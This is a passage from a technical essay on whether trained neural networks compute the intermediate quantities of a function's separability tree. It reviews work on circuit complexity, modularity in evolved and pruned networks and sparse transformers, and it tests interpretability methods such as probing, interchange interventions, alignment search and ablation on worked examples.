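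Uhlig showed in 1974 that the savings can be much larger. Most Boolean functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates. Kretschmer explains Uhlig's proof that a circuit of about this size can evaluate any such function on many separate inputs at once. The idea is already visible with two inputs, x and y. Split f into f₀, which applies when the first bit is 0, and f₁, which applies when it is 1. Then build one circuit for each of three functions:

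- g₀ = f₀
- g₁ = f₀ ⊕ f₁
- g₂ = f₁

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is 1 when its two inputs differ. We write x′ and y′ for the remaining bits. We can always compute f(x) and f(y) using each of the three circuits at most once.

| First bit of x | First bit of y | f(x) | f(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | g₀(x′) | g₁(y′) ⊕ g₂(y′) |
| 0 | 1 | g₀(x′) | g₂(y′) |
| 1 | 1 | g₀(x′) ⊕ g₁(x′) | g₂(y′) |

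If x starts with 1 and y with 0, we swap them. Each circuit takes one bit fewer than f and is about half the size of a circuit for f, so the three together are about 1.5 times that size, rather than twice. Splitting on the first three bits requires nine circuits of about an eighth of the size, for a total of about 1.125 times.

Unlike the selector circuit, this one produces both f(x) and f(y). A tree would be right about these quantities, but its branches would not correspond to separate parts of the circuit, because g₁ helps compute f(x) on some inputs and f(y) on others. The functions that gain most, those that need about 2ⁿ/n gates, have so little structure that a circuit can hardly do better than store their tables of values. Trained networks usually learn more regular functions.

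Another counterexample uses ordinary arithmetic. A bilinear system is a set of sums of products, such as the entries of the product of two matrices. In 1973 the mathematician Volker Strassen asked whether computing two bilinear systems that share no variables always takes as many multiplications together as it does separately. Only multiplications between inputs count, not additions or multiplications by constants. Shitov (2017) proved in *A counterexample to Strassen's direct sum conjecture* that some pairs of systems take fewer multiplications together.

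Some networks take three lists of inputs, and each hidden unit multiplies three weighted sums, one from each list. The output adds up the units. Shitov's theorem implies that there are polynomials P and Q, with no inputs in common, for which the smallest such network for P + Q has fewer units than the smallest networks for P and Q combined. At least one of its units must read inputs of both polynomials, because otherwise we could split the network into one for P and one for Q. Every smallest network of this kind for P + Q therefore mixes two groups of inputs that the addition at the root of the tree separates.

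Shitov's proof uses very large systems, but many small ones behave as Strassen expected. *Tensor rank of the direct sum of two copies of 2 × 2 matrix multiplication tensor is 14* (2022) shows that two separate multiplications of 2 × 2 matrices require fourteen multiplications of numbers, twice the seven needed for one, so sharing work between them saves nothing.

Both kinds of counterexample require exact answers, but networks can also share units by tolerating small errors, especially when few inputs are active at the same time. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a network with one hidden layer that approximates "a and b" for every pair among m on-off inputs. There are about m²/2 pairs, but the number of units grows only roughly as m^(2/3). Each unit contributes to many answers, and the interference between them stays small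 because most inputs are off. Efficiency here means using fewer units for a given error. If a network shared units in this way between two groups of a tree, the interference would make the function slightly inseparable, and a test with a tolerant threshold could miss this.

### Which cost does training reduce?

These results show what a computation with the fewest gates or multiplications can look like, but training instead reduces the error on the data, often with an added penalty on the weights. The form of the penalty matters. The nested and mixed networks differ only in the layer that combines the four squared inputs. To compare them fairly, we can scale s and d by 1/√2, so that both networks add their last two squares with weight 1.

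| Cost | Nested | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring units | 6 | 6 |
| Connections in the layer that combines the squares | 4 | 8 |
| Sum of squared weights in that layer | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights in that layer | 4 | 5.66 |

The usual penalty, weight decay, is the sum of squared weights, and it gives both networks the same score, as it does for every angle α. A penalty on the number of connections or on absolute weights favours the nested network. *KAN 2.0* mentions a related penalty on the size of a KAN's learned curves, so there is some reason to expect a KAN trained with it to keep the groups apart. Even then, training may not reach the solution with the lowest penalty. For example, the skull network trained by gradient descent had the same architecture as the orderly one that evolved on Picbreeder, so it could have used the same weights, but it did not.

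## Do trained networks compute the intermediate quantities in the tree?

Only some trained networks compute the intermediate quantities in the tree, even among networks that fit the same function equally well. We can't determine which ones do from efficiency alone, so researchers have trained networks on functions whose structure they knew and examined the hidden units. Networks computed the intermediate quantities most often when training penalised connections or removed most of them. After ordinary gradient descent, single units often did not represent these quantities, although later work found related structure in combinations of units.

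In most of these experiments the inputs are zeros and ones, so a node quantity is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

### Evolved networks with a cost on connections

The first clear results came from simulated evolution. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small networks to read an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on each side. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the network had to report whether both sides showed one. The tree for this task has a node for each side, because each side's pixels affect the answer only through whether they show an object.

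Each run evolved a population of 1,000 networks by mutation and selection for 25,000 generations. In 50 runs, selection rewarded only correct answers. In another 50, it also rewarded a low connection cost, which was the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections. The table compares the best networks from these runs. Its last two rows come from a follow-up experiment, which started with networks that already made no mistakes.

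| | Correct answers only | With a connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a pair of units that answer the left and right sub-problems perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Runs in which the wiring separates left inputs from right inputs | 0% | 56% |
| Median modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

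With the units sorted into clusters, the modularity score is the share of connections that fall inside clusters minus the share expected there by chance. A network of two equal halves, with no connections between them and no further clusters inside either, would score 0.5.

In at least 17 per cent of the runs with a connection cost, the wiring separated left from right, but no pair of units solved both sub-problems perfectly.

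The adaptation times are consistent with the low-cost networks having computed the two answers separately. Suppose one unit outputs L and another outputs R, each 1 if its side shows an object and −1 if it doesn't. Then L + R − 1 is positive only if both sides show an object, and L + R + 1 is positive if either does. The network can switch tasks by changing only a constant in its last unit. A network without such units may have to reorganise much more.

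Part of the contrast could come from differences in the functions the networks compute rather than in how they implement them. The median network evolved without a connection cost got about 5 of the 256 possible patterns wrong, so it computed a slightly different function, whose tree may lack the two nodes. But Clune and colleagues also searched for accurate networks at every combination of connection cost and modularity, and found perfect ones throughout the range. Those networks all have the same tree because they compute the same function.

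### A deeper tree

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, repeated the comparison on functions with more levels. Their main example takes eight bits:

((x₁ and x₂) ⊕ (x₃ and x₄)) and ((x₅ and x₆) ⊕ (x₇ and x₈))

For the input 00 11 01 11, the four pairs give 0, 1, 0 and 1. The two ⊕ operations then both give 1, and so does the final "and". The tree has a node for each of these seven operations.

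To measure whether a network computed these steps, Mengistu and colleagues counted the sub-problems it solved. A unit solves a sub-problem if some threshold on its output separates every input whose answer is "true" from every input whose answer is "false". If no single unit did this, they tried every possible group of units in the same layer, looking for a threshold on the sum of the group's outputs.

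Networks evolved with a connection cost solved significantly more sub-problems than networks evolved without one, which tended to combine all the inputs in the first layer. Both groups ended up with similar accuracy, so a failure to learn the function is unlikely to explain the difference.

The measure allows sums of units, so it can find some, but not all, of the quantities that no single unit represents. The mixed network for the running example has units for s = u + v and d = u − v. Adding these units gives 2u, so a search over sums would find u. It would miss v, which requires subtracting d from s. The researchers also did not change the units to see whether the output changed accordingly, so the measure shows only that a network represents an answer.

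A modularity score is a poor substitute for looking for the node quantities themselves. In a further experiment, Mengistu and colleagues kept the connection cost but also selected against modularity. The resulting networks were no more modular than those evolved for accuracy alone, yet they solved significantly more sub-problems. Modular wiring can also appear when the tree has no separate branches. Clune and colleagues had their networks report whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which depends on all the pixels together. A connection cost made the wiring more modular here too, though less so than on the original task.

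### Evolution and gradient descent

These results may not carry over to networks trained by gradient descent. A mutation can delete a connection, and selection then favours networks with fewer connections. Gradient descent changes many weights slightly at each step, and weight decay shrinks weights but does not favour the nested network over the mixed one. The evolved networks also had very steep activation functions, so their units behaved almost like switches, and a single unit could hardly represent a blend of several quantities.

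Clune and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for their results. The weights in their main experiments could only be −2, −1, 1 or 2, but networks with real-valued weights gave similar results. Networks without a connection cost did not become modular even when mutations were ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one, so the modularity came from selection for low connection cost.

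Even in simulated evolution, whether modularity rises depends on how the search works. *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?* (Qin, Gedeon and McKay, 2018) studied simulated networks of ten genes that switch one another on and off. The networks first had to maintain one pattern of active genes, and later also a second pattern that reversed the states of half the genes. After the second pattern was added, modularity fell when the program always kept the ten best networks and chose parents through small tournaments, but rose when it kept no elite and chose parents in proportion to their fitness.

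Qin and colleagues then removed all connections between the two groups of genes by hand, which often made a successful network fitter. Better modular solutions existed nearby, but the search had not found them, and the researchers could not fully explain why. Gradient descent also did not find the orderly skull network.

### Gradient descent on functions with a known tree

The unit swapping in *KAN 2.0*, which shortens connections by reordering the units in each layer, gave mixed results on two tasks.

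On one task, the networks received ten bits and had to output whether the two bits in each of five pairs differed. After the swaps, the five modules were visible in both the KAN and the perceptron, although the KAN's were simpler. The other task was to compute the majority of three majorities. The KAN's modules were visible even before the swaps. In the perceptron, the first layer's weights showed some of the grouping, but the overall structure was unclear.

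The perceptron may still have computed the three majorities, because several units could represent a majority jointly, and no reordering would gather it into one unit. The first task was also easier in one respect, because the network never had to combine its five outputs. *KAN 2.0* applied unit swapping and the tree converter to different functions, so its experiments do not show whether a network with the correct tree also has matching wiring.

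The paper also reports an importance score for each connection in a KAN trained on the running example. An earlier score measured only how much the signal on a connection varied, and it wrongly ranked x₃ and x₄ above x₁ and x₂. The new score works backwards from the output, so it excludes signals that later layers discard, and it correctly gave all four inputs equal importance. But equal importance does not show which inputs combine first, so it is compatible with the nested, expanded and mixed networks.

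Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, tested ordinary training more directly. They trained ReLU networks on a function with four inputs and four outputs, in which the first two outputs depend only on x₁ and x₂ and the other two only on x₃ and x₄. To measure how strongly an input connects to an output, they multiplied the sizes of the weights along each path between them and added up the results:

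strength = Σ over paths of |w₁| × |w₂| × … 

If a network keeps the two halves separate, the paths that cross between them should be much weaker than the paths within them. The crossing paths were significantly weaker in networks with one hidden layer, but there was no significant difference in networks with two or three, even though every network learned the function perfectly.

An output can have strong crossing paths from inputs it does not depend on. Suppose a network computes y = ½(x₁ + x₃) + ½(x₁ − x₃), which equals x₁. The path strength is ½ + ½ = 1 for both x₁ and x₃, because the measure ignores the minus sign. The deeper networks may also have mixed inputs and then cancelled the unwanted ones, and tests on their outputs would still have found a clean separation.

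### Removing connections after training

Patil and colleagues then repeatedly removed the smallest weights from each network and retrained it, for as long as it stayed accurate. The crossing paths became significantly weaker in the deeper networks too.

They also used a function whose sixteen outputs all depend on the four inputs through the same intermediate steps, three in the first stage and two in the second. A network with hidden layers of three and two units could learn it, but wider networks spread the computation over nearly all their units. Removing weights usually reduced the second hidden layer to two important units but did not reduce the first to three. Removing whole units first and then individual weights reduced both layers to these sizes.

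The method also worked on images. Patil and colleagues trained networks to classify two handwritten digits at once. After pruning, 33 of 36 networks had split into two completely separate modules, one for each digit.

These pruned networks are good evidence that sparse solutions tend to follow the structure of the task, but weaker evidence about the networks before pruning. Each round of pruning and retraining changes the weights. The final network computes much the same function as the original, so both should have nearly the same tree, but perhaps only the final one follows it.

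### Combinations of units

A network can represent two quantities separately even when neither has its own units. In the mixed network, for example, rotating s and d by 45 degrees recovers u and v, up to scale. Experiments that examine only individual units or groups of units can miss this separation.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for it in recurrent networks trained on eleven tasks from cognitive science. They report the most detailed results for two. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it must report which of two stimuli is stronger.

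They looked for two parts of the hidden activity such that deleting the first impairs only the first task and deleting the second impairs only the second. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. Saha and colleagues scored its strength, subtracting for damage to the task that should have been spared. They tried three ways of dividing the activity, each more flexible than the last:

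| How the activity is divided | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| By units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By directions, after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By directions, after a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In networks using softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, 74 per cent of the units specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks. Searching for better groupings of the tanh units raised their score only to 0.08. The tanh networks showed no separate parts when judged by units, but showed a moderate separation after the rotation.

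A flexible enough search might find a separation that the network doesn't have. To limit this risk, Saha and colleagues restricted how far the linear map could stretch the activity and tested the divisions on new data. The search can also settle on a poor solution, so a better division may exist even when the score is low.

Larger models showed a similar pattern. In an image model, the researchers looked for one set of directions that captures an image's content and another that captures its artistic style. With the most flexible map, an image's nearest neighbours in the style directions were 16 times as likely to share its style as its nearest neighbours in the content directions. When the map could only regroup units, the ratio was 1.1. This evidence is weaker than that from the recurrent networks because the researchers measured which images each set of directions places close together,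 but didn't delete anything to see what the model uses.

The recurrent networks' separate tasks, though, differ from branches of one function, because the network performs only one task on each trial and never has to combine their results. In the running example, every output depends on both u and v, so deleting the pattern for u would make almost every answer wrong even if the network kept v intact. To detect the separation, we would have to check whether the output still changed with v as it should.

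*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) splits classifiers into smaller models for particular classes. After the split, language models largely preserved their decisions on borderline cases, while vision models often did not. This kind of division is even further from a tree, because the parts correspond to different answers a classifier can give, not to quantities it computes on the way to one answer.

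### Two subroutines and one answer

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) studied a task closer to the tree case, which a network can solve by combining two intermediate results. The network received four images, each containing two shapes. In three of them, one shape was inside the other and touching it. The network had to pick the image that broke this rule. It could compute "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the answers, or it could learn to recognize the complete pattern directly.

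The researchers trained a network to more than 99 per cent accuracy, froze its weights, and searched for a small subset of them that could compute "inside" on its own. If separate parts of the network handled the two halves of the rule, this subnetwork should do well on images that broke the "inside" half and badly on images that broke the "touching" half. Deleting it from the full network should have the opposite effect.

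Lepori and colleagues found this pattern in many cases, in both image networks and a small language model that had to check grammatical agreement. Some results were mixed. When the rule combined the number of shapes with whether they touched, the image networks had a distinct part for detecting touching, but counting appeared to be spread more widely.

The search for a subnetwork can find apparent structure that training did not produce. As a baseline, the researchers repeated the search on networks with random weights. Three of their results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from this baseline. The others did, so they are better evidence of what the trained networks had learned.

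These subroutines would not appear in a separability tree, because "inside" and "touching" depend on the same pixels and a tree would have to divide the pixels between them. A network can therefore have separate internal parts that its tree does not show.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformer language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

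For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Freezing the circuit instead and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task.

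One of the tasks has a natural intermediate quantity. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, a program needs to know how deeply the lists are nested. Gao and colleagues describe how the sparse model does this:

1. It marks each opening bracket in the text so far.
2. An attention head averages these marks over all the text so far and stores the result as a measure of depth.
3. A second attention head compares this measure with a threshold and predicts two closing brackets if it is high enough.

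The model does compute an intermediate quantity, but it is the average number of opening brackets per token, which, unlike true nesting depth, depends on the length of the list. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close only one bracket on a long nested list, and it did. They could also make it close two brackets on a flat list by placing unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment.

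A tree for the correct rule would have a node for depth, and on short lists the model's average could easily be mistaken for depth. The two can be distinguished only on inputs where they differ, and on those inputs the model's function also differs from the correct rule. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may compute a similar average, but the shared failure alone does not prove that they do.

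The small circuits may not describe what the full models do. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results but also presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' true computations. This mismatch could arise because the search rewards any small circuit that performs the task, whether or not the full model relies on the same steps. Gao and colleagues say that their test, which freezes units at their average values, is imperfect and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

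A method for simplifying a network can also hide steps that the network takes. Cross-layer transcoders are separately trained models that reproduce a network's layers using more interpretable features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small Boolean model whose workings are known, and shows that they can replace a circuit of several successive steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same behaviour. Someone who relied on the replacement would wrongly conclude that the original model computed no intermediate quantities.

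There is also some evidence for sparsity at the level of single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. But Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and do not expect them ever to be as efficient. Most large models will therefore remain dense, and results from sparse models can only suggest what to look for in dense ones.

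### What predicts a match?

Depth, as well as sparsity, affects whether a network computes the intermediate quantities. Patil and colleagues trained networks on a function with five levels of intermediate steps. After pruning, networks with enough layers for all five levels could show the whole hierarchy. Shallower networks kept the first groups of inputs separate but merged the later steps into one module. A shallow network can fit a function with a deep tree, but it may have too few layers to compute each node in turn.

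The function's structure also matters. Patil and colleagues recovered the parts of a function more reliably when those parts shared few inputs and when many outputs used the same part. The branches of a separability tree share no inputs, so they fully meet the first condition. They do badly on the second, because each node feeds only the node above it. In the running example, u is used only once, so a network saves less by computing it once and storing it than it would if sixteen outputs needed it.

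Pretraining a model on general data may also help it develop separate parts. Lepori and colleagues found that their language models did so more consistently with pretraining, but they saw no such benefit in their image networks.

A network may also skip an intermediate quantity because it has a shortcut. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) examines tasks of the form g(f(x)), where, for example, f maps a book to its author and g maps the author to a birthplace. Language models computed f(x) as an intermediate step on some tasks, but on others they seemed to go directly from x to g(f(x)).

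The best predictor was how the models represent words. A language model turns each input word into a vector and uses another set of vectors to score possible output words. For some tasks, adding roughly the same vector to the vector for each x leads to the correct answer. In the example, adding one fixed vector to any book's vector would lead to its author's birthplace. Models tended to answer such tasks directly, without a readily detectable representation of f(x). Whether a network computes an intermediate quantity can therefore depend on what it has learned about the inputs and answers, as well as on the structure of the function.

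## Which internal checks can test the tree against the network?

To test a tree node that joins x₁ and x₂ and has the node quantity h, we can treat it as the claim that some internal site carries h, up to rescaling, and that later layers use this site to compute the output. The site could be a single unit, a group of units, or a direction in a layer's activity, meaning a fixed weighted sum of the layer's units. We can try to read h from the site, change the inputs while holding h fixed and see whether the site's activity changes, swap the site's activity between two inputs, or remove the site. A network that doesn't follow the tree can still pass some of these checks.

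### From a node to a prediction

Geiger and colleagues divide this kind of work into three stages. Researchers propose an algorithm, search for sites that might hold its intermediate quantities, and then intervene on those sites to see whether the network behaves as the algorithm would. A separability tree supplies the proposal. For a single node, the rest of the procedure could run as follows:

1. Decide in advance whether a site may be a unit, a group of units or a direction.
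2. Search the layers for sites from which a probe can read h.
3. Check that the site's activity stays the same when the inputs change but h does not.
4. Swap the site's activity between pairs of inputs and compare the output with the prediction.
5. Repeat the last two steps on inputs that played no part in choosing the site.

Steps 3 to 5 don't require a formula for h. Two settings of x₁ and x₂ count as having the same h if they give the same output whatever the other inputs are, and we can find such settings by running the network. To predict the result of a swap, we run the network on an input that combines the node's group of inputs from one example with the remaining inputs from another.

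Deeper trees also imply which node feeds which. The eight-input function from *KAN 2.0* has a node t = u² + v² above the nodes for u and v. If u is 2 and v is 1, then t is 5. Swapping in u = 5 should change the value at the site for t to 26. If we make the same swap but hold the site for t at 5, the output should not change, because u should affect the output only through t.

Geiger and colleagues tested a tree of this kind in BERT, an early language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answers came from a tree-shaped algorithm that compared matching words, then matching phrases, then whole sentences. The researchers looked for 14 of the algorithm's intermediate nodes in each of 11 BERT layers. BERT answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly, and its internal computation partly matched the tree.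 A recurrent network that answered only 46 per cent correctly showed no such structure.

### What a probe can find

A probe limited to weighted sums can't compute u from the raw inputs, but it can still recover u at a layer where the network hasn't computed it. In the running example, the nested, expanded and mixed networks all begin by squaring the four inputs. At that layer, a weighted sum of x₁² and x₂² gives u exactly, although none of the networks has added anything yet.

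A probe can also miss a node quantity if it is trained to predict that quantity on the wrong scale. In the expanded network, a weighted sum of the fourth-degree terms gives u², but no weighted sum gives u. A researcher who probes that layer only for u would get an imperfect fit, even though u² is an equally good label for the node.

One safeguard is to train a second probe on labels assigned at random. If it does as well as the original, the original probe may have memorised its examples. Geiger and colleagues used this control on BERT and found almost no difference between the two probes for words such as "every" and "not", which are so few that either probe could memorise them.

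Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that later layers use what it reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a language model's activity into features and ranks them separately by how heavily a probe relies on them and by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "true" and "false". Many features that mattered to the probe appeared to have little effect on the answer. A successful probe is therefore a good reason to test a site further, while a failed one shows only that the quantity isn't available there in a form the probe can read.

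### Swapping a node quantity

An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses the site. In the running example, f = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², let the base input be (1, 1, 1, 0) and the source input be (2, 1, 0, 0). The base gives u = 2, v = 1 and an output of 5, and the source gives u = 5, v = 0 and an output of 25. If we run the network on the base but replace u with its value from the source, the output should be 5² + 1² = 26.

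| Network | Activity taken from the source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | u | 26 |
| Expanded | x₁⁴ only | 20 |
| Expanded | x₁⁴, x₁²x₂² and x₂⁴ together | 26 |
| Mixed | s only | 13 |
| Mixed | d only | 17 |
| Mixed | s and d together | 25 |

The nested network passes. The mixed network fails whichever units we swap, because s and d each combine both pairs of inputs. The expanded network fails if we swap x₁⁴ alone, but passes if we swap all three of its first-pair units together.

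The expanded network passes because 26 is also the output for the hybrid input (2, 1, 1, 0). An interchange will give this result at any site that holds all the network's information about x₁ and x₂ and none about x₃ and x₄. The input layer is one such site, since overwriting x₁ and x₂ themselves gives 26 in every network that computes f. An interchange on a group of units can therefore show that the network keeps two groups of inputs separate up to that point, but not that it has reduced either group to one number.

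A single unit that passes for every pair of inputs is much stronger evidence. Such a unit must distinguish all values of u. One continuous number can do this only if it is a rescaled version of u, by the bottleneck argument given earlier.

The choice of source also matters, because copying the source's entire state into the network gives 25, which is hard to tell from the predicted 26 if the network has small errors. The source (2, 1, 0, 2) would be better, since its own output is 41 and the prediction is still 26. A source with the same u as the base would be useless, because the predicted output would not change and a site with no effect on the output would pass the test.

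### Holding the node quantity fixed

Testing for invariance distinguishes the nested network from the expanded one. If we move (x₁, x₂) from (1, 1) to (√2, 0), the node quantity u stays at 2. The nested network's unit also stays at 2, but in the expanded network, the units for x₁⁴, x₁²x₂² and x₂⁴ change from 1, 1 and 1 to 4, 0 and 0. Together, these units carry more information about x₁ and x₂ than u does.

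The site's value must also stay the same when only inputs outside the group change. In the mixed network, s stays at 3 during the same move, but if x₃ then rises from 1 to 2, s rises to 6 although u has not changed. The site's value must still change when u does, because a unit that is always zero would pass every invariance test.

This check needs to measure the activity itself. A related method, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, replaces a network's activity on one input with its activity on other inputs that a hypothesis treats as equivalent, and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same. If we replace the activity of the expanded network's three units with their values at (√2, 0), the activity changes but the output remains 4 + 1 = 5, so testing the output alone would not distinguish the two networks here.

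However, the expanded network passes if we allow directions as sites. A weighted sum of its three units equals u². This sum is 4 before and after the move, and swapping only the component of activity along the corresponding direction gives 26. The network never computes this partial sum as a separate number, because its last step adds all six terms at once, but the three units affect the output only through this sum.

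### Gradients of hidden units

We can use gradients to test invariance to small changes. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, treats a neuron as a function a(x) of the network's inputs. The neuron encodes a quantity g(x) if a = φ(g) for some invertible φ. As in the tree converter's symmetry test, the gradient's direction identifies g but not its scale, so Wetzel looks for a g whose gradient is parallel to the neuron's at every input.

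A unit that carries u must have a gradient along (x₁, x₂, 0, 0). At the input (1, 2, 0, 3), the units of the three networks compare as follows.

| Unit or combination | Direction of its gradient | Matches u? |
|---|---|---|
| u in the nested network | (1, 2, 0, 0) | Yes |
| x₁²x₂² in the expanded network | (2, 1, 0, 0) | No |
| s in the mixed network | (1, 2, 0, 3) | No |
| (s + d)/2 in the mixed network | (1, 2, 0, 0) | Yes |

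We could run this comparison without knowing u. The output's gradient at that input is (20, 40, 0, 108), and its first two entries are proportional to (1, 2). If the tree describes the function correctly, a unit for the node should have a gradient whose first two entries are also proportional to (1, 2) and whose other entries are zero. A match at one input is weak evidence, so the comparison has to cover many inputs.

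Wetzel's own aim is to find a formula. The method trains a classifier, collects the gradient directions of its output neuron before the final squashing function, and uses a genetic algorithm to search for a formula whose gradient directions match. In one experiment, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both above 1 in one class and both below 1 in the other, so either product is enough to tell the classes apart. A direct search for a formula that fits the labels returned x₁x₂, but the search on the network's gradients returned x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. The network's output before squashing correlated strongly with this sum and only weakly with either product alone. A formula can therefore reproduce a network's decisions but depend on a different quantity than the network does.

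The method applies to hidden neurons in principle, but the paper's experiments interpret only output neurons, and Wetzel classifies the approach as functional, not mechanistic. The method also cannot capture information spread over several neurons, so for the mixed network we would have to find the combination (s + d)/2 first. A match also doesn't show whether later layers use the neuron. For example, the unused unit in Geiger and colleagues' adding network holds i + j and would pass perfectly.

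### Searching for directions

Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. As Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, the method multiplies a layer's activity by an invertible matrix, replaces some of the coordinates with those from a source input, and multiplies by the inverse matrix to return to the original units. It then adjusts the matrix, but not the network, until the swaps produce the outputs that the proposed algorithm predicts. The score is the share of new swaps for which the prediction is correct. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that has perfect accuracy on its task but fails some of these swaps under a particular alignment.

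In the mixed network, the search should find (s + d)/2, which is u, and (s − d)/2, which is v. Replacing the first with 5 and leaving the second at 1 gives s = 6 and d = 4, so the output is (36 + 16)/2 = 26, as predicted. So the mixed network passes this test when we apply it to directions, although it fails on individual units.

Not every mixture can be undone this way. For example, the sum-and-difference network for xy has units p = (x + y)² and q = (x − y)² and output (p − q)/4. If its tree describes the mechanism, the network keeps x and y apart until it combines them. The base input (3, 2) gives 6, and the source input (4, 1) gives 4. Replacing only x should give 4 × 2 = 8.

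| Activity taken from the source | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 1 | 6 |
| p | 25 | 1 | 6 |
| q | 25 | 9 | 4 |
| p and q | 25 | 9 | 4 |

None of these swaps gives 8. Rotating the two units first doesn't give 8 either, since the highest output from swapping any single direction is about 6.4. The tree correctly describes the network's function, but the network has already mixed x with y at this layer.

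The same network passes the swap test one layer earlier. Before squaring, its units hold x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, and half their sum is x. Changing x to 4 while keeping y at 2 makes them 6 and 2, and the network returns (36 − 4)/4 = 8. A failed swap is therefore evidence against only one site and one kind of alignment map. To reject the tree as a description of the network, researchers have to search all the layers where the node could be.

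The kind of map used also limits what passing the test can show. When x > y > 0, (√p + √q)/2 = x, so a map that can take square roots would let the squared units pass too. Grant and colleagues restrict their analysis to linear maps and cite an argument that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear map can align a network with any algorithm.

### States that no input produces

Swapping can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. When we copied only d from the source into the mixed network, s was 3 and d was 5, which implies v = −1. That is impossible because v is a sum of squares. The output of 17 shows how the later layers respond to that state, but it may be weak evidence of how they work on real inputs.

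Grant and colleagues prove that this problem is common. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one state on the edge with the second coordinate of another can give a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Every possible swap of single coordinates stays within the natural states only if those states fill a box aligned with the coordinates. They also tested three common methods, including distributed alignment search, and found that all three moved activity away from its natural distribution.

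Some of these unnatural states are harmless. Swapping u² along the weighted direction in the expanded network changes its three units from 1, 1 and 1 to 4.5, 8 and 4.5. No input produces these values, because for any input the square of the middle unit equals the product of the other two. But the next step uses only the units' weighted sum, so this mismatch has no effect.

Other unnatural states activate pathways that the network does not normally use, and the swap may then give the right answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, so they didn't affect the models' normal answers, but some interventions could activate them. Turning the pathways off showed which successful swaps had depended on them.

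On a task of choosing "he" or "she", distributed alignment search often found the planted pathways. For the three kinds of pathway that were easier to detect, 81 to 100 per cent of the search's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. A swapped state's distance from natural states was a poor warning sign, and two common distance measures did worse than chance on this task. A better test kept later units within their ranges on ordinary inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test worked less well when each unit stayed in its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

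In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful swaps depended on out-of-range activity. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did on a grammar task, but only when the researchers excluded the directions most likely to hold the real signal from the search. These results suggest that such dependence is rare in ordinary tests on some models, though the check can't detect every hidden pathway.

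Separability trees make this easier to check because we know which state a successful swap should produce. If the site is the only route from x₁ and x₂ to the output, then after the swap every later unit should have the value it has on the hybrid input (2, 1, 1, 0). In the nested network, the last two squares should be 25 and 1. We can therefore compare all the later activity, not just the output, with a natural run.

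### Removing a site

Selective ablation means removing a site's activity and recording which abilities the network loses. Saha and colleagues used it on their recurrent networks. In the running example, removing the site for u should stop the output from responding to x₁ and x₂, while its response to x₃ and x₄ stays correct. If we fix u at any value, raising v from 1 to 4 should still raise the output by 15.

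The replacement value can affect the result. Setting u to zero is harmless here because it leaves v². But if the root were a product, uv, setting u to zero would make every output zero, so an intact v would appear to have no effect. Fixing u at its average would avoid this problem. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three replacements in a language model: zero, the average, and the value from a contrasting input. The first two can push activity outside its normal distribution. All three showed the same modular pattern in that model, but the contrasting value reduced accuracy the most because it pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

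Ablation can show which inputs a site matters for but not which quantity it holds. For example, fixing the expanded network's three units for the first pair has the same effect as fixing u in the nested network. If removing a site has no effect, the network may not use it, or may keep a copy of the same quantity elsewhere.

### Comparing a network with known implementations

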